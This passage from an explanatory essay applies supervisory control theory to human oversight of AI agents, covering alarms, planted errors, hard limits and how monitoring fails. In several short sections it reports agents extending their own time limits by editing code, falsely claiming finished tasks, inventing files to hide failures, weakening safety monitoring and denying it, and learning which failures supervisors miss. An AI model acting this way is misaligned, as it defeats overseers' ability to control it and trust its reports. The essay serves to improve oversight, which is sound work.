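Prevention is attractive because it can reduce the number of uncorrected actions even if the supervisor gets no better at spotting them. Suppose an agent takes 40 problematic actions in a week and its supervisor corrects half, which leaves 20. If a plan prevents half of the 40, and the supervisor corrects half of the rest, 10 remain. Without the plan, the supervisor would have to correct 75% to get the same result.

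Whether people stepped in also depended on recognising that a risky moment needed their judgment. When an agent clicks "Continue" on a page where the button also starts a paid subscription, the supervisor can see the mistake and has a chance to stop it, but the click looks like any other click on "Continue".

Checking more does not help if people check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected an agent's output, but often failed to obtain the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Sometimes they misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Visible failures could prompt them to look more closely, but the effect did not always last.

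This suggests that a supervisor should ask whether the tests pass and also what result would reveal the error. For the theatre's refund rule, that meant trying to cancel a ticket for an evening performance.

More detailed records do not solve this by themselves. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said the agent's reasoning disappeared once the final answer appeared, and another found its history of operations hard to validate. Of the survey respondents, 52.3% check the result after the agent has finished. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising the agent's actions by goal instead of listing them in order, so that users can compare the work with what they asked for.

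### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and extends it. People who delegate more work have fewer chances to look for evidence, consider alternatives and solve problems themselves, so they gradually lose the abilities they need to judge the agent's work, and newcomers may never acquire those abilities.

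The authors also describe a feedback loop that starts when a tired supervisor approves a plan because it reads well. If a developer then uses approvals as a training signal, the next model learns to write what tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely. An agent could also learn which failures its supervisor tends to miss.

Some of the evidence is directly about agents, such as the shortcuts developers take when they review code, but much of the evidence for lost ability comes from other uses of AI. One study found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. This may only reflect that they were doing less of the writing at the time, rather than a loss of writing ability. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing the same supervisors without AI over months or years.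 The feedback loop is a plausible prediction, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi do not report a case in which the whole loop was measured.

The best reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They may learn where agents tend to fail and spend their effort only there. This fits the behaviour of experienced Claude Code users, who approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. The authors answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for a person to authorise, often as part of a long plan already under way. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses.

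Adaptation probably helps with familiar kinds of failure. It helps less with new ones, because a supervisor who has learned to check only where the last model went wrong may miss errors that the next model makes elsewhere. It also does not preserve the skill needed to do the work by hand. The position paper's broad claim that overseeing agents degrades the overseer is therefore plausible, but the evidence does not yet show how quickly or how much.

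### Remedies that researchers have tested

According to the National Academies, intermediate levels of automation, which keep people involved in the work, improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the problems of being out of the loop. Involvement can also worsen performance. Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer's decisions too.

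Alerts can regain a distracted supervisor's attention. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012), participants supervised simulated vehicles for two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggest that alerts help people who are distracted much of the time, but may not suit those who can stay attentive on their own.

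An alert can also go to another machine. In *CURA* (2026), an alarm monitors an agent that operates a computer. When the alarm's risk score crosses a threshold, a second model, Claude Opus 5, reads the task, the plan, the recent steps and the current screen. It can send the agent a short correction or clear the agent's working context and make it plan again, up to twice per task.

The alarm detected problems much more reliably than the second model fixed them. Of the 69 tasks that reached the second model, 46 still failed, compared with 2 of the other 292. In a replay of recorded runs, the alarm also went off in 46 of 290 successful tasks, or about 16%.

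That false alarm rate would be a bigger problem with a more reliable agent. Suppose an agent fails at 10 of 1,000 tasks and the alarm catches all 10. If it also goes off in 16% of the 990 successful tasks, the supervisor gets about 158 false alarms, or nearly 16 for each real one. People may then start dismissing alarms without reading them, as they do with approval prompts.

Some failures happen too fast for an alert to help. Bainbridge argues that if a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. US fighter aircraft have a system that takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The National Academies say it has saved several lives but warn that it may also make pilots complacent. Where stopping is safe and causes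 little disruption, an automatic stop is simpler, and the supervisor can investigate without time pressure.

A team can plant errors to check whether reviewers are still paying attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest giving reviewers a break or more training when they miss too many. Bainbridge had earlier warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A team can reduce this risk by adding the errors to copies of finished work and telling reviewers afterwards which ones it planted.

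Practice at manual work most directly addresses Bainbridge's concern about skill. She proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or use a simulator if that is impractical. Experiments reviewed by the National Academies found that periods of manual control can reduce workload, increase engagement, improve performance and help people retain their skills.

However, the benefits are not consistent. In Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people performed a control task while also monitoring a gauge. The automation ran for anywhere from none to all of the time, and people controlled the task manually for the rest. The share of time under automation changed how hard people found the work and how well they monitored the gauge, but it had little effect on their situation awareness or their performance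 on the main task.

Practising the ordinary task also gives no experience of the faults that require a takeover. Simulators can reproduce rare faults that the trainer knows about, but not unforeseen ones. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching general strategies for diagnosing problems instead of fixed responses. A developer could practise by repairing a broken copy of a program without an agent's help, starting from the program's logs and recent changes. This exercises takeover skills more directly than writing a new feature by hand.

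## Where an AI agent differs from a remote manipulator

A plant operator who takes over from the automatic controls can read the temperature and pressure from gauges, but the supervisor of an AI agent often has no information as dependable. Partly for this reason, several researchers doubt that supervisory control suits agents, while others have applied it to them and found it useful.

### Objections to the theory

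Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) make the broadest objection in *Human control of AI systems*, arguing that supervisory control is a poor fit for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI agents run on. Some of their reasons apply to any automation: operators lose track of the situation and trust the system too much, fixed roles stop fitting when circumstances change, and designers focus more on performance than on legal and moral risks.

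Five further problems are specific to foundation models:

- They process more data, faster, than a person can follow.
- They cannot reliably tell the supervisor which tasks are beyond them.
- They can respond differently to the same input, so the supervisor doesn't know what abnormal behaviour would look like.
- They are so complex that a display either leaves out important information or overwhelms the supervisor.
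- They do so much of the work that people lose the sense of being in control and responsible.

Tsamados and colleagues call supervisory control "negative" because the person steps in only to correct the system. They prefer human-machine teaming, in which the person and the machine share an understanding of the task, reassign roles as they go, and both contribute throughout.

The "negative" label fits only part of Sheridan's framework. Planning and teaching shape the work before anything goes wrong, and the developers studied by Park and colleagues put much of their effort there. Tsamados and colleagues accept that supervisory control could become the main approach again if AI models became more predictable, so their objection is mainly to unpredictability. That would also make teaming harder, since person and machine have to understand each other's abilities. They concede that this is arguably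 the hardest requirement for foundation models to meet, and they cite a review of 76 studies of teaming that found a severe lack of tests in real-world settings.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, criticise Tsamados and colleagues for concentrating on control and not discussing oversight. In their terms, control prevents failures before or during operation, as when a person approves a command before it runs. Oversight mostly sets policy or detects and remedies failures afterwards, as in an audit of last month's commands.

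According to control theory, control requires a known system and sufficient feedback. Manheim and Homewood conclude that nobody can meaningfully oversee a language model's changes to complex software in real time, because even the software's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. Tests and formal proofs can still check the code.

For limited, well-understood systems, they are hopeful. They suggest that even a simple measure can help a team evaluate its supervision:

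share of errors put right = coverage × detection × remediation

If a team reviews 80% of an agent's runs, finds 60% of the errors in them and repairs 90% of those it finds, it corrects 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 43% of all errors. Manheim and Homewood, however, doubt that either control or oversight will be enough for many future autonomous systems. Their doubt limits the theory of supervisory control more than it contradicts it, because Sheridan and Verplank's definition already confined the machine to short periods and restricted conditions.

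Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that users can supervise agents only if the companies that build the agents give users the means to know what an agent can do, observe what it is doing, control how it works and intervene in time. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work, but a pause button is little help to users who can't tell when the agent should be stopped.

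This criticism is aimed at products, and the designers of SUPERMAN would probably have agreed with it, since they took care to show the operator what the computer was doing. But Brooks built and operated the system, so he could add whatever he found missing, while most users of agents depend on the builder to do that. Passi and Singh suggest, for example, letting users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. They also want employers to give supervisors the time and authority to stop an agent.

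According to *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), supervisory control generally assumes that person and machine take clear turns, which fails when many agents run continuously. This assumption fits work with a single arm, but in the fan-out experiments one person kept several robots moving at once. The paper also treats supervisory control as a source of ideas for allocating attention.

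### What researchers gain from the theory

Baum and colleagues use Sheridan's framework, though they object that it was built for physical systems, whose results anyone can check against clear facts. Because monitoring is the hardest of the five functions to perform when overseeing an agent, they move much of the supervisor's work to before and after the run.

Baum and colleagues propose that the user write an agenda stating the agent's purposes, what it may do, what it should consider when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand back control. After inspecting the agent's work, the user revises the agenda, much as Sheridan's supervisor learns from one task to plan the next. They think high-risk uses should wait until someone can build an agent whose work can be checked against such an agenda.

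*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) uses supervisory control theory as a point of comparison. The researchers surveyed software engineers twice, six months apart, in late 2024 and early 2025, and proposed the term "supervisory engineering work" for directing an AI system, evaluating its output and correcting it. Ordinary measures of review time leave out directing, because it happens before there is any output.

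Unlike operators in traditional supervisory control, the engineers had no target state to measure the output against. They also supervised actively rather than passively, and they decided from prompt to prompt what to delegate. The difference between active and passive supervision has probably shrunk since, because agents now run long enough for developers to leave them and wait. A similar comparison with traditional supervisory control led Park and colleagues to add waiting to Sheridan's functions.

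Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that decades of automation research have already addressed some of the questions people now ask about overseeing AI. The new problems they identify include opaque models, agents that depend on one another, and performance that changes over time.

Most of these researchers borrow the theory's description of the supervisor's job. The theory's methods for pacing and measuring that job also assume that the supervisor knows the target, receives accurate feedback and can set enforceable limits. The analogy fails if a difference between agents and manipulators removes one of these assumptions. If the same methods still work with new numbers, such as a higher error rate, the difference only changes a parameter.

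### An agent interprets its instructions

When SUPERMAN's operator pressed the button for removing a nut, the computer ran a stored program, whereas an agent has to work out what its user means. Suppose a museum asks an agent to delete duplicate entries from its catalogue. Two entries read "blue vase, 18 cm, 1890" because the museum owns a pair. A curator would know this, but the agent deletes one of the entries.

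Managers face this problem with new staff, but staff learn an organisation's unwritten rules through training and experience, and a manager can check their understanding by talking to them. Baum and colleagues point out that correcting an agent in conversation may not change how it behaves later, so the user has to write more down.

Writing more detailed prompts also has drawbacks. In one small experiment by the biologists whom Passi and Singh observed, the agent did slightly better with a detailed prompt than with a short one, but it had to process more text and so cost more to run. The biologists also worried that a detailed prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, leaving little of the method for the agent to work out.

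An agent may also interpret the same instruction differently on another run, so one good run is only a sample of what it might do.

Like an AI agent, Robonaut's software had to interpret its supervisor, but it chose from a small set of known actions. The differences between an agent and a remote manipulator change the parameters of supervisory control, so an agent's supervisor needs more time for planning and should expect a higher error rate. The formula for step size also needs one adjustment, because it treats mistakes as independent, while a misunderstood instruction can affect every action that follows. The first step should therefore be short. For example, the museum could have the agent list 20 supposed duplicates before it deletes any.

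### Errors can look like success

In one of the biologists' tasks, the agent had to measure how fruit flies' speed changed when a light came on. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly's result was close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin. The biologists found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had worked.

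The table uses invented numbers to show why the method matters even when the answer is right. Each number is a change in speed in millimetres per second, and the agent uses only fly B.

| | Fly A | Fly B | Fly C | True average | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recording | 4 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Second recording | 4 | 6 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Move-and-wait works because the delayed picture eventually shows the error. Here, the supervisor could study the first answer indefinitely without finding anything wrong. The analogy fails when the agent's result is the only evidence, because the control loop stays open however often the supervisor looks.

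A separate measurement can close it again, as visual odometry does when Perseverance's wheels slip. The lead researcher in the biology laboratory used a similar check on another task, in which the agent labelled when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. He plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate as the fly walks.

Each check catches only some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The plot still looks plausible, so the researcher would have to compare some labels with the video to find the error. With suitable checks, the remaining difference between an agent and a remote manipulator is a parameter, the share of errors that the supervisor finds.

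Some work cannot be measured this way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* notes that long texts and code often have no single correct answer. A charity's director can judge whether a grant application is persuasive but cannot measure how far it is from the target, whereas Black could measure the distance between a peg and a hole. The director can still plan and review the work, but measures such as neglect tolerance depend on whose judgment is used.

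### An agent chooses its own subgoals

Passi and Singh write that a user who gives an agent a goal delegates discretion as well as action. They cite the AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers limited how long each experiment could run. When experiments took too long, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

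Perseverance also chooses its own path, but within limits set by its planners. The analogy fails if an agent can rewrite its limits, because the supervisor no longer knows what it might do while unattended. The remedy is to put the limits where the agent can't change them. For example, a separate program could end each experiment after an hour, whatever the agent's code contains. The agent's choice of subgoals then matters much less, and the supervisor can treat a poor choice like any other error.

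Reasonable subgoals can still add up to a bad result. Baum and colleagues imagine that the research leader's correspondence agent declines meetings. Students tend to ask at short notice, when the time has already gone to journalists or collaborators, so each refusal has a good reason. Suppose 30 of a month's 120 requests come from students. If the agent declines 20 of those and 20 of the other 90, it refuses 67% of student requests and 22% of the rest, although supervising students is an important part of the research leader's job.

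The research leader would not see this by approving each refusal separately. They need a second, less frequent review of the totals, and have to know which totals to compare. Sheridan and Hennessy's framework already has loops that run at different intervals, so adding this review changes the supervisor's schedule without changing the theory.

### An agent's account of its work may be false

A study of live agents cited by Baum and colleagues found that agents reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of agents weakening its safety monitoring, including one in which the agent falsely denied doing so.

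Robots also send false information. Wheel slip, for instance, makes a rover's distance reading too high, but engineers understand the cause and can correct for it. An agent's false report is harder to correct for because it may appear precisely when the task has failed. Asking the agent to confirm its report only produces another statement from the same source.

Reading the full record takes time, even when the answer to be checked is short. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need about half an hour to read them.

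Because of this difference, supervision fails if it relies on the agent's own report. For oversight during a run, Shi and DiFranzo require an independent basis for judgment, limits on the agent's authority, checkpoints that reflect the risk, and a stop mechanism that works. In the charity's database migration, the supervisor can count the changed records directly instead of trusting the agent's summary. The summary is then like a faulty gauge next to a working one, and the older methods apply again.

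A team can also test how honestly an agent reports failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests deliberately deleting a file and then asking the agent to summarise it. A reliable agent should report that the file is missing.

### An agent can act much faster than its supervisor

If an agent changes ten prices a second in an online shop and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent will have changed another 300 prices by then. Manheim and Homewood call this a speed mismatch, because the harm is done before anyone can react. A car's fuel injection also works too fast for human supervision, so engineers build limits into the controller. The shop could similarly have its software reject any price change of more than 20%.

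Software can pause an agent after any number of actions, however quickly it works, so speed changes only a parameter of supervisory control. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Stopping an agent can be easier than stopping a vehicle, which may keep rolling after the command arrives. Engineers can also try out a fast series of actions in a copy of the environment.

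Pausing the agent limits the damage but doesn't shorten the review. The amount of review an agent needs also doesn't depend on its accuracy alone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also compares two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. A team that chose between them by accuracy alone could therefore give its reviewers about a third more work.
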